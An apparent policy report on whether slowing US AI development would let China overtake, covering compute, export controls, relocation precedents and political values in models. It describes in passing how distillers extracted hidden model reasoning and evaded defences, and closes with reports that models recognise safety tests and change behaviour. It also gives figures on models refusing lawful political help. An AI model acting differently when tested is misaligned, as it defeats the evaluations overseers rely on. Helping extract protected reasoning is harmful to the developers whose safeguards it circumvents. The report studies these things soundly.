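The comparison would change more suddenly if China pooled its chips. AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of advanced AI, assumed in a scenario that China would put two-thirds of its chips into one national project. That project would have 10% of the world's AI compute, against 15% to 20% for the leading American company. The group still expected the United States to lead by three to six months. But the American company would have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese project, so halving its compute would eliminate that advantage. If China's total share is closer to Epoch's 10% than to the 15% implied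 by the scenario, a pooled project would have less than 7%, and the American company would remain slightly ahead even with half its compute. A compute cap is therefore much riskier if China responds by pooling its chips and the United States does not pool its own.

Talent matters less than compute in this analysis. AI Futures Project models a case in which AI multiplies a company's research workforce by a thousand, and finds that progress speeds up only 25 times because the researchers must wait for compute. A Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would therefore barely speed up progress. This modeled result depends on how strongly experiments limit progress, but its direction agrees with Epoch's view.

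China cannot soon replace American chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the estimated capacity of the largest American one. AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if Washington enforces its export controls poorly, and only in the late 2030s if it enforces them well.

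These dates are a problem for a long slowdown. The same group argues that the American advantage would be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s. Pacing is meant to delay this rapid self-improvement. A delay of a year or two from 2027 would still put it before most estimates of when China will become independent in chips, but a much longer delay might not. With weak enforcement, the group expected the American lead to shrink to nearly nothing by 2030 in any case.

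### The controls of autumn 2026

In the autumn, American companies and the US government acted against both of China's main sources of help. In August researchers had found a way to extract the hidden reasoning of American models, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close it. Both companies now conceal the full reasoning and use automated classifiers to detect distillation attempts. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse, so failed attempts cost money. It says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, and Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. At OpenAI, testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

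Anthropic expects attackers to get around the new defences. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training other models on these reconstructions improved them dramatically. Programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, is especially hard to protect. Many of the actions Claude requests, such as editing files and running tests, happen on the customer's own computer, so they can't be hidden from the customer. Chinese companies can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it.

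On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train advanced models. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of that rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would therefore require stopping roughly half of the rented compute. A month of delay in compute adds less than a month to the American lead, because Chinese companies can still learn from American models.

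How much the rule will stop is uncertain. It exempts chips that companies use only to recommend content to users, and the operator of the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. Intermediaries have already got round earlier controls, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the new one firmly.

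There are early signs of an effect. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the new defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the gap could grow to about nine months, from three to six. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that it could almost double without distillation. Both are forecasts, and the models that Chinese companies released in autumn 2026 were mostly trained before the controls took effect.

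The controls lengthen the lead, which gives American companies more time, but Chinese companies that can no longer copy American models also no longer slow down when American companies do. If the controls ended distillation completely, the lead would grow to 13 months by IFP's estimate. Chinese companies would then work at full speed, so American companies at half speed would lose their lead after 26 months, the same figure as if China still copied but could overtake only through its own research. Supporters of pacing therefore cannot fully count on both a longer lead from the controls and a follower that slows down with the leader.

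## Whether restricted work moves abroad

A restriction at home could also help other countries directly, if the restricted work moves there. Researchers have measured this in several fields that one country restricted and others did not. How much work moved, and whether it came back, varied widely.

### What can move, and how fast

Frontier AI needs researchers, capital, chips and paying customers. Customers and capital can move fastest. A business that uses a model over the internet can often switch to another provider within days, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Investors can move money just as quickly, but it can only fund frontier AI where there are enough chips and electricity. Researchers take months to move because they need a job offer, usually a visa and often a willing family. Data centres can't move. Their owners could ship the chips abroad, but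 only to a country that has the buildings and power for them, and only if American export controls allow it.

Figures on relocation often combine two cases: restricted developers take their work abroad, or they stop and foreigners already in the field do more. The restricting country's share of the work falls in both cases. But if nobody moves, the rival gains no new skills or equipment, and the restricting country can resume the work when the rule ends.

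### Embryonic stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal grants only to study cell lines that already existed. They could still work on new lines with private or state money, but only in a separate laboratory. President Barack Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

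Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the federal limits on stem cell research reduced American work in the field. They counted how many later papers by American and by foreign scientists cited 16 of the field's founding papers each year. Because the American share of science was shrinking anyway, they made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in the United States in 1998 and excited biologists, but the federal government put no special limits on it. They estimated the policy's effect as how much more ground Americans lost in stem cells than in RNA interference.

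Relative to foreign output, American output was 51% lower than expected in 2001, 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The August policy can't explain all of the fall in 2001, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues think scientists were already holding back after the 2000 election, when nobody knew what the new government would allow.

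The recovery happened mostly at rich universities. Output at the top 25 returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. American scientists also worked more with foreign colleagues. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell below the expected level only in 2001, so part of the work went abroad, but American scientists stayed home and shared in the results.

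*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) covered the whole decade and found no significant overall loss. Americans contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, compared with 29% of papers on other stem cells in the same years and 34% of those on RNA interference. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so a slump in those years barely affects the total. State funding also helped later. States provided $250 million in 2007, and from about that year publications rose steeply in the states that had started funding the research early and fell in those that never funded it.

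Other countries restricted the research more than the United States did, and they lost more. Vakili and colleagues identify ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, where laws or strong social norms constrained the research itself rather than just one source of funding. These countries produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 28% of those on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference. Israel and Singapore, which had permissive rules, each produced 4% of the embryonic stem cell papers and about 1% in the other two fields. The laws may not have caused all of the gap, since a public that objects to a kind of research may also produce fewer scientists who want to do it. Still, the ten countries' share of embryonic stem cell papers was less than half their share in either neighbouring field, and they had not caught up by 2010.

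The American recovery is less reassuring for AI than it looks. Scientists recovered because the rule left them other sources of money, but a binding limit on training would leave AI developers no such alternative. The slump also lasted about three years, several times longer than the American lead in AI.

### Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining was a much harsher rule, and it applied to an industry that was far easier to move. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record, and the winner receives new coins. Miners need cheap electricity and an internet connection, but little else ties them to a place.

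In September 2019 China had 75.53% of the world's Bitcoin mining power. Its share had fallen to roughly half of that by the time the government banned mining in June 2021. Global mining power then dropped by 38% within the month, Rauchs (2021) reports in *Geographic shift*, using data that mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings) gave to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Declared mining in China fell to zero. Between the end of April and the end of August, the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%.

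Part of that rise occurred simply because the largest producer shut down, which increased everyone else's share. But mining outside China also grew in absolute terms. According to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), capacity in the United States rose from 26 exahashes per second (a measure of computing power) in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022. Global mining power had nearly recovered to its pre-ban level by late December, six months after the collapse, and it set a record in February.

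This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. American capacity was already growing quickly before the ban, so some of the later growth would have happened anyway. The location data are also unreliable. In September 2021 China's reported share jumped from zero to 22% in a single month, faster than anyone could build hidden facilities on that scale. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many Chinese miners had never stopped, but had hidden their location over the summer by routing their traffic through other countries, and later stopped hiding it. So the ban moved fewer machines than the first figures implied.

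China's ban on Bitcoin mining still caused a lasting change. In 2026 China had 12% of the world's mining power and the United States had 37.4%, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026), which uses another company's estimates. Kazakhstan benefited less. Power cuts began there within months, the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones, and by January 2022 the country's share had fallen to 13%. Even an industry this mobile had trouble staying where electricity ran short, and frontier data centres also need a great deal of electricity.

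### Visas for skilled workers

The evidence on visas, which concerns people, has the strongest research design of these cases. American companies hire many foreign engineers and scientists on H-1B visas, which Congress caps. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon 2024) examines what multinational companies did when they could not get enough of these visas. According to Glennon's research brief for the Cato Institute, the data measure the shortage by comparing the number of visas each company requested with the number it received.

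Glennon used two natural experiments. In 2004 the H-1B visa limit fell sharply, which hurt companies that had relied on H-1B workers and made little difference to the rest. The dependent companies then increased employment at their foreign offices by 27% more than the others did, according to NBER's summary, *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). In 2007 and 2008 there were so many applications that the government held a lottery. This comes close to a true experiment, because a company's luck has nothing to do with its plans for expansion abroad. Companies that fell further short of the visas they wanted were more likely to open foreign offices and to add staff at the ones they had.

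For every visa the government refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad. The most international companies hired 0.9, so nearly all of their affected jobs moved abroad. Most of the hiring was in China, India and Canada, and research-intensive jobs moved most. Companies without foreign offices could not do this, so the average across all employers is probably lower than 0.4.

These jobs left the United States but stayed inside American companies. If an American AI company answered a restriction by opening a laboratory in Vancouver, as Microsoft did when visas were scarce, the same managers would still decide how its models behave, so the frontier would not pass to a developer with other values. The United States would still lose something to Canada, because skilled immigrants tend to make the people around them more inventive. An office in China would be more likely to help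 a developer with other values, because engineers who train there can later work for Chinese competitors.

Visa limits also differ from AI rules because they keep people from entering a country instead of driving them to leave. The closest evidence on departures is Qian's figure that 87% of Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions were still there after six years. They stayed despite political tension between the United States and China, but the United States also offered them the most chips and the fastest-moving companies during that time. Nobody knows how many would stay if the country halted AI development for a long period.

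### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally ran a short experiment in restricting AI. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. Amazon and other companies then warned officials that users could get round its safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a more restricted model for vetted customers, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans.

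About two weeks later, the government let around 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

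Chinese companies saw an opening at once. Within a day of the order, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and told international customers that the episode proved they could not rely on American models. Moonshot released a programming model, Kimi K2.7-Code, the same day. The following Monday, Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. Shen (2026), in the *South China Morning Post* article *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, also described an opening for Chinese companies that want to expand abroad.

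Zhipu must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the order, because a model of that size takes longer than a day to train. The withdrawal gave Zhipu publicity and a sales argument but didn't make its model more capable. The share price reflects what investors expected customers to do, which may not be what customers did. Most had little reason to leave quickly, because Anthropic's other models kept working and the company directed users to the next best, Claude Opus 4.8, as AI Central's *Grounded* notes. Moonshot's much stronger Kimi K3 came out in July, when Anthropic was already restoring access, so Kimi K3 had to compete with Fable 5 for customers.

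The best figures on what customers did come from Ramp, a payments company that sees the spending of 70,000 American businesses. After Fable 5 returned, its share of their spending on Anthropic products stopped growing at 11%, and they adopted it more slowly than earlier flagship models. Channel 24's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, a Ukrainian report on the data, gives price as the main reason. Businesses kept Fable 5 for their hardest tasks and gave routine work to older Anthropic models or open-weight Chinese ones. OpenAI gained the most, helped by the much cheaper GPT-5.6, and had annual revenue of $40 billion.

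The main winner was another American company, whose own release the government had also held back. The figures can't isolate the effect of the withdrawal, because the price difference would have drawn customers away anyway. They also leave out businesses in Europe and Asia, which had the most reason to worry about another order from Washington. Any lasting damage from the withdrawal was probably among those businesses.

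Several national leaders in Europe responded to the US restrictions on Mythos by calling for European frontier models, according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, proposed offering Anthropic legal certainty, capital and market access to move its headquarters to the European Union. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the idea unrealistic because Anthropic is a patriotic company and the Trump administration would probably retaliate.

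Shortages of chips and electricity also make it hard to build a frontier company in Europe, despite the many reasons the order gave for building one outside the United States. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says Europe lacks large data centres and enough power generation, which in Germany is back at its 1985 level. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can build competitors to Fable 5 at all, and would prefer to secure access through contracts and credible trade threats. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes both, along with researchers who want Europe to invest heavily in its own models.

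### What makes a shift last

Most of the differences between these cases come from how easily the inputs move, how long the rule lasts, and whether the restricting country controls something others cannot get elsewhere.

| Restriction | Mobility of the inputs | Duration | Scarce input at home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stem cell funding | Low | 2001–2009 | Leading laboratories and rich donors | Slump of about three years, then recovery |
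| Stem cell laws in ten countries | Low | Many years | None | Lasting loss of share |
| Chinese Bitcoin ban | Very high | Since 2021 | None | Lasting loss of share |
| US visa limits | High for multinationals | Since 2004 | None | Partial move, inside American companies |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | High for customers only | Under three weeks | The models | Publicity for Chinese rivals, no clear lasting loss at home |

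The US government can restrict AI development at home and still limit where the work goes, which China could not do when it banned Bitcoin mining. Both industries run on large numbers of specialised chips, but nobody stopped Chinese miners from taking their machines to Kazakhstan or Texas, and the industry was gone within six months. An American AI company that wanted to leave would need the US government's permission to take its most advanced chips to many countries, and could not legally take them to China. It could not easily buy replacements either, since the United States and its allies make nearly all such chips.

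The November export rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. Without a limit on renting, a cap on the compute that American developers may use could therefore pass computing power to the Chinese competitors it was supposed to leave behind. The cap would leave some of the developers' chips idle, and the owners would look for other customers to rent them.

The control also weakens as China builds up its own chip production. If a slowdown lasted into the 2030s, researchers and investors would have years to settle elsewhere, much as stem cell research settled in Israel and Singapore. A long halt in the United States alone is therefore the restriction most likely to cause a lasting shift. But other countries' leading companies would overtake American ones mostly with people and chips they already have. Relocation would probably add little to that in the first year.

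Customers are the exception, because no export control stops them from leaving. They can switch to a Chinese open-weight model whenever it is good enough, and switch back if American models improve. Losing customers leaves American companies with less revenue to spend on their next model, but it is easier to reverse than losing laboratories.

### Why bans predict little about testing rules

A cryptocurrency miner who stayed in China and obeyed the ban earned nothing, so almost any move that cost less than the business was worth made sense. A company that must test its AI models before release can stay in business, and leaving would spare it only the tests, which would delay it by perhaps a week. To leave, it would have to find new data centres, power and export licences, and persuade hundreds of researchers to emigrate. Few companies would do all that to avoid the tests, even if they resented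 them.

A government can also make passing the tests a condition of sale. If the United States did this, a company that moved its laboratory abroad would still have to pass them to keep its American customers. A ban on training cannot work this way, because a company could train a model abroad and still sell it in America.

Anthropic's conduct in June fits this reasoning, although one case over less than three weeks is weak evidence. When the government stopped the company from selling its two best models, it negotiated, accepted security conditions and resumed sales, and did not take up Austria's idea. OpenAI accepted a limited release and still did well that summer.

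Mild rules can still do harm if nobody can predict them. American stem cell output fell by half relative to foreign output in a year when scientists were mostly still guessing what the policy would be. In June 2026, Europeans' main complaint was that a foreign government had switched off a product overnight without fully explaining why. A testing rule that leaves companies unsure what will pass, or lets officials withdraw a model without notice, could drive away customers and investors who would have accepted the tests.

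## How far a developer's society shapes its AI systems

Even if a restriction did cause American companies to lose the frontier, the argument against it would still depend on its third premise, that the new leader's systems carry the values of the society where their developer works. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking Chinese and American models about politics. Chinese models avoid subjects the Communist Party forbids and repeat its positions more often than American models do, especially when a question concerns China. On other subjects, models differ less by country, and American models have also picked up some of Beijing's views.

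### How values get into a model

A model first learns common opinions, along with grammar and facts, from its pre-training text. The developer influences what it learns by choosing which text to include.

Developers then shape the model's behaviour through feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Another AI model can compare the answers instead, using principles the developer has written. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which explains why the model should act in certain ways.

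When customers use the finished model, the company can add hidden instructions to each conversation and run filters that block certain prompts or answers. A developer can comply with a law on content at any of these steps, by changing the training text, the feedback or the filters. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes most of these steps in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), but it could not tell from a model's answers which step was responsible for them.

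For anyone who downloads an open-weight model, it matters whether a society's influence comes through training or through a filter on the company's servers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server filter affects only people who use that company's service. Every copy of the model keeps whatever training has put into the weights.

### What the Chinese government controls

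The Chinese government can influence all of these steps. Article 4 of its generative AI rules, issued in the summer of 2023, requires AI to uphold “core socialist values” and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it can offer a chatbot to the public. It must also ensure that its training data are lawful, and screen and retrain its models to prevent illegal content. In 2024, 238 services completed the required filing.

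The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, checks whether companies comply, and its auditors pay particular attention to answers on politically sensitive subjects. The agency says that during a 2025 campaign it got the developer Baichuan to stop using questionable data sources and got other companies to block political content more effectively. The state therefore influences both the training text and the filters, but it leaves the engineering to the companies, as it has long done with social media.

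Beijing also influences training text without regulating AI, and this influence reaches American companies. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24% did. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that they were trained on such material.

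To test the effect of Chinese state media, Waight and colleagues used it to further train Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. After only 6,400 documents, the new version gave the more pro-government answer to Chinese questions nearly 80% of the time. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that after 64,000 documents, the model described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between companies, because the researchers changed the training themselves. It doesn't show that Beijing planted the documents to influence AI. State media fill much of the Chinese internet anyway, partly because censors have removed so much else.

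### Political pressure in the United States

American officials also want to influence what models tell people. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement following an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The FTC (2026) says a company could be illegally deceiving its customers if it distorts its system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. It also argues that federal law overrides state laws that would force companies to change their models' output, and gives Colorado's AI law as an example.

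Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the Commission repeatedly warns of companies with hidden plans to indoctrinate users with progressive ideology. One of the Commission's examples is a developer that alters facts to correct what it believes are "historical injustices". So although the proposal sounds neutral between left and right, a company that wants to avoid an investigation might move its model's answers towards the administration's views.

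The FTC's proposal is much weaker than the Chinese system. It targets hidden distortion, and the FTC does not approve models before release or give companies a list of values to uphold. But the proposal makes an American model's politics depend partly on who governs in Washington, so the "American values" in a model may change after an election.

### Tests for state narratives

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The models answered 190 questions in their own words in this test, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags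 DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 12% of its answers in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for American models. The ratio sounds more dramatic than the percentages, since about seven in eight of DeepSeek's answers were free of such talking points. CAISI, the US government center that ran the tests, also has an interest in the result. Its task is to assess “adversary AI”, and the Commerce Secretary used its report to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

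CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later with a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* puts it level with DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI examined DeepSeek's much stronger V4 Pro in spring 2026, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers only capability and cost. The published government scores for party narratives are therefore about a year old, and Chinese developers have released several generations of models since.

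### Refusals

Pan and Xu measured refusals to answer as well as propaganda. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered protests, dissidents and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

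Some Chinese models also made up answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap could have causes other than regulation, such as weaker engineering or different customers. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 less sensitive topics that people in China can discuss freely, and the gap between countries was much smaller. ChatGLM, the model that refused least, was also the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect. Both findings suggest that regulation contributes to the gap, but one early model is weak evidence and the study cannot prove the cause.

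In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, changing only the cities and the name of the government between versions. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of the same requests about a foreign democracy and 28% of those about a fictional place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese, it refused and directed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same.

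The refusals also resemble Chinese censorship. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could help people organise. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help with mobilising people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of the government, which favouring the party would not by itself explain.

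Yet the same researchers found no reliable national difference in a broader comparison. They matched harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones and tested whether Chinese models refused the political ones disproportionately. The estimated difference was 18 percentage points, but about a quarter of random splits of the eight models into two groups gave a difference at least as large. The estimated difference also disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. So the evidence for Chinese political control is strong for requests about China but weak for politics in general.

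American models treated China differently too, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. The Oversight Board found a similar pattern for other authoritarian countries when it asked ten models, nearly all American, for protest flyers and critical poems. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about governments that restrict speech and 14% of requests about freer ones, even though the testers were in Australia, where such criticism is legal.

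Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write all five flyers against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. American developers working under the same laws therefore produce models that behave very differently, and some of these models apply foreign speech restrictions to people those restrictions don't cover. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments that allow free speech, and they often advised against protest in other countries because of the danger to protesters, so avoiding criticism of a government doesn't necessarily mean that a model favours it.

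### Political outlook beyond China

Refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square are weak evidence of a model's wider outlook. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for such an outlook without asking models for their opinions, because answers to direct questions vary a lot with the wording. They asked 19 models to describe each of 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they asked the same model to rate how the description's writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. They then averaged the ratings for each of 61 labels, such as support for human rights or for nationalisation.

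American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, while the Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. This comparison changes both the developer's country and the language, so the national difference looks larger than it would if only one of them changed. Buyl and colleagues also compared models by region across languages and still found differences, but the most striking was between models from Arab countries and all the others.

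Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was more international in outlook, and Baidu's was closer to China and Russia. The researchers suspect that this reflects the markets the companies wanted to serve, but they did not try to identify the causes. Their findings therefore fit the paper's title, which refers to creators, better than they fit a claim about countries. The models they tested date from 2024 and are several generations old.

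*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the link between an American developer and American policy look weaker still. The researchers had GPT-5, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek vote on 5,555 contested resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly had adopted. GPT-5 supported nearly all of them, Claude often abstained and DeepSeek opposed the most. All four models' positions were farthest from that of the United States.

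This seems to be mainly because the resolutions endorse broad humanitarian, development and arms control principles, which Washington often rejects as part of a larger diplomatic package. A model that reads only the text tends to agree with the principle. Many Americans would too, so the result shows that the model differs more from the US government's votes than from American society.

Models can still react to the name of a country. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) kept a policy the same but changed which state endorsed it, and found that the models' ratings changed. On a security question, Claude Sonnet was the most sensitive to Chinese and Russian endorsement. A foreign ministry that used such a model to assess proposals might get a judgement of the sponsor instead of the proposal.

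### The language of the prompt

The same Chinese model usually follows the party more closely in Chinese than in English, but not on every measure.

| Source | What it measured | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic | DeepSeek V3.1 answers with misleading party talking points | 5% | 12% |
| NIST | Party talking points that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with | 7% | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese models' political answers that evaded the request | 2% | 23% |
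| Liu and colleagues | Extra refusals by Chinese models when a request concerned China | 62 points | about 20 points |

The last two rows are best read together because, in Chinese, the models more often evaded a request without openly refusing, either by pointing to official channels or by giving heavily qualified help. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how helpful they were in Chinese. But evasion explains only part of the drop from 62 points to 20.

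A model may answer a question in one language and refuse it in another. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested GLM-Z1, a Chinese model that gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, even provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. It had the information, so gaps in its training text can't explain the refusals. Six of the eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when the question was in Chinese.

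American models also give answers friendlier to Beijing when prompted in Chinese. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare commercial models' Chinese and English answers without knowing which was which. The raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. An automated comparison put the figure for Claude Opus at 88%. The same pattern appeared for other countries that control their media. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that all nine models, whatever their origin, framed their answers more like the Chinese state when prompted in Chinese, with increases of 3 to 26 percentage points.

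Pan and Xu, by contrast, found that a model's country of origin mattered more than the language. The two results are compatible because Pan and Xu counted refusals, while the other study measured how models framed their answers. Developers can make a model refuse through training or a filter, and the Chinese government punishes companies that don't. Framing probably depends more on the training text in each language, and American and Chinese developers largely use the same text.

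### Whether retraining removes the effect

If users can cheaply remove a model's political outlook, it matters less which country's model they download. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a focus on financial reasoning. It then gave both models 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The new model's answer was that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities.

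CTGT tested only one pair of models and can't explain why the censorship didn't carry over. It also sells distilled models, though none that use Chinese models, so it benefits if customers trust distillation.

*Guided Intelligence*, a paper by Sweden's psychological defence agency (MPF), supports the view that a developer's society shapes its AI systems. MPF consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what the Chinese Communist Party calls guidance of public opinion. The agency worries that Europeans could get Chinese government narratives from a local chatbot without knowing which model it runs on.

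The developers' different methods may explain these results. A company that distils a model copies only the behaviour in the answers it collects, and CTGT collected answers for financial work. A company that adapts the Chinese model itself keeps its weights, including any outlook they encode. If so, developers can avoid inheriting an outlook more easily than they can remove it. But the Llama experiment suggests that removal shouldn't be hard in principle, since a few thousand documents were enough to move a model towards Beijing's views. Nobody has yet shown how many documents it takes to move a model back across all subjects and languages.

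Albergotti points out that if people can easily retrain a model to remove censorship, they can also remove its protections against hacking. Most chatbot users never retrain a model, so they get the outlook the developer chose.

### From answers to actions

The evidence so far concerns what chatbots say, but the people who fear a Chinese lead are thinking of far more capable systems, which would carry out long tasks for companies, ministries and armies. Kimi's refusal to help with a petition in a Chinese city is weak evidence of how a much stronger successor would plan a military operation or run a power grid. The UN voting study recommends that governments test models on the decisions the models will actually take part in, which no one can yet do for these more capable systems.

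Models can also recognise that someone is testing them and change their behaviour. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 did this in 60% of cases, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, nearly 80%. This makes tests of both Chinese and American models less reliable, and the problem may get worse as models improve, because the researchers attribute DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning.

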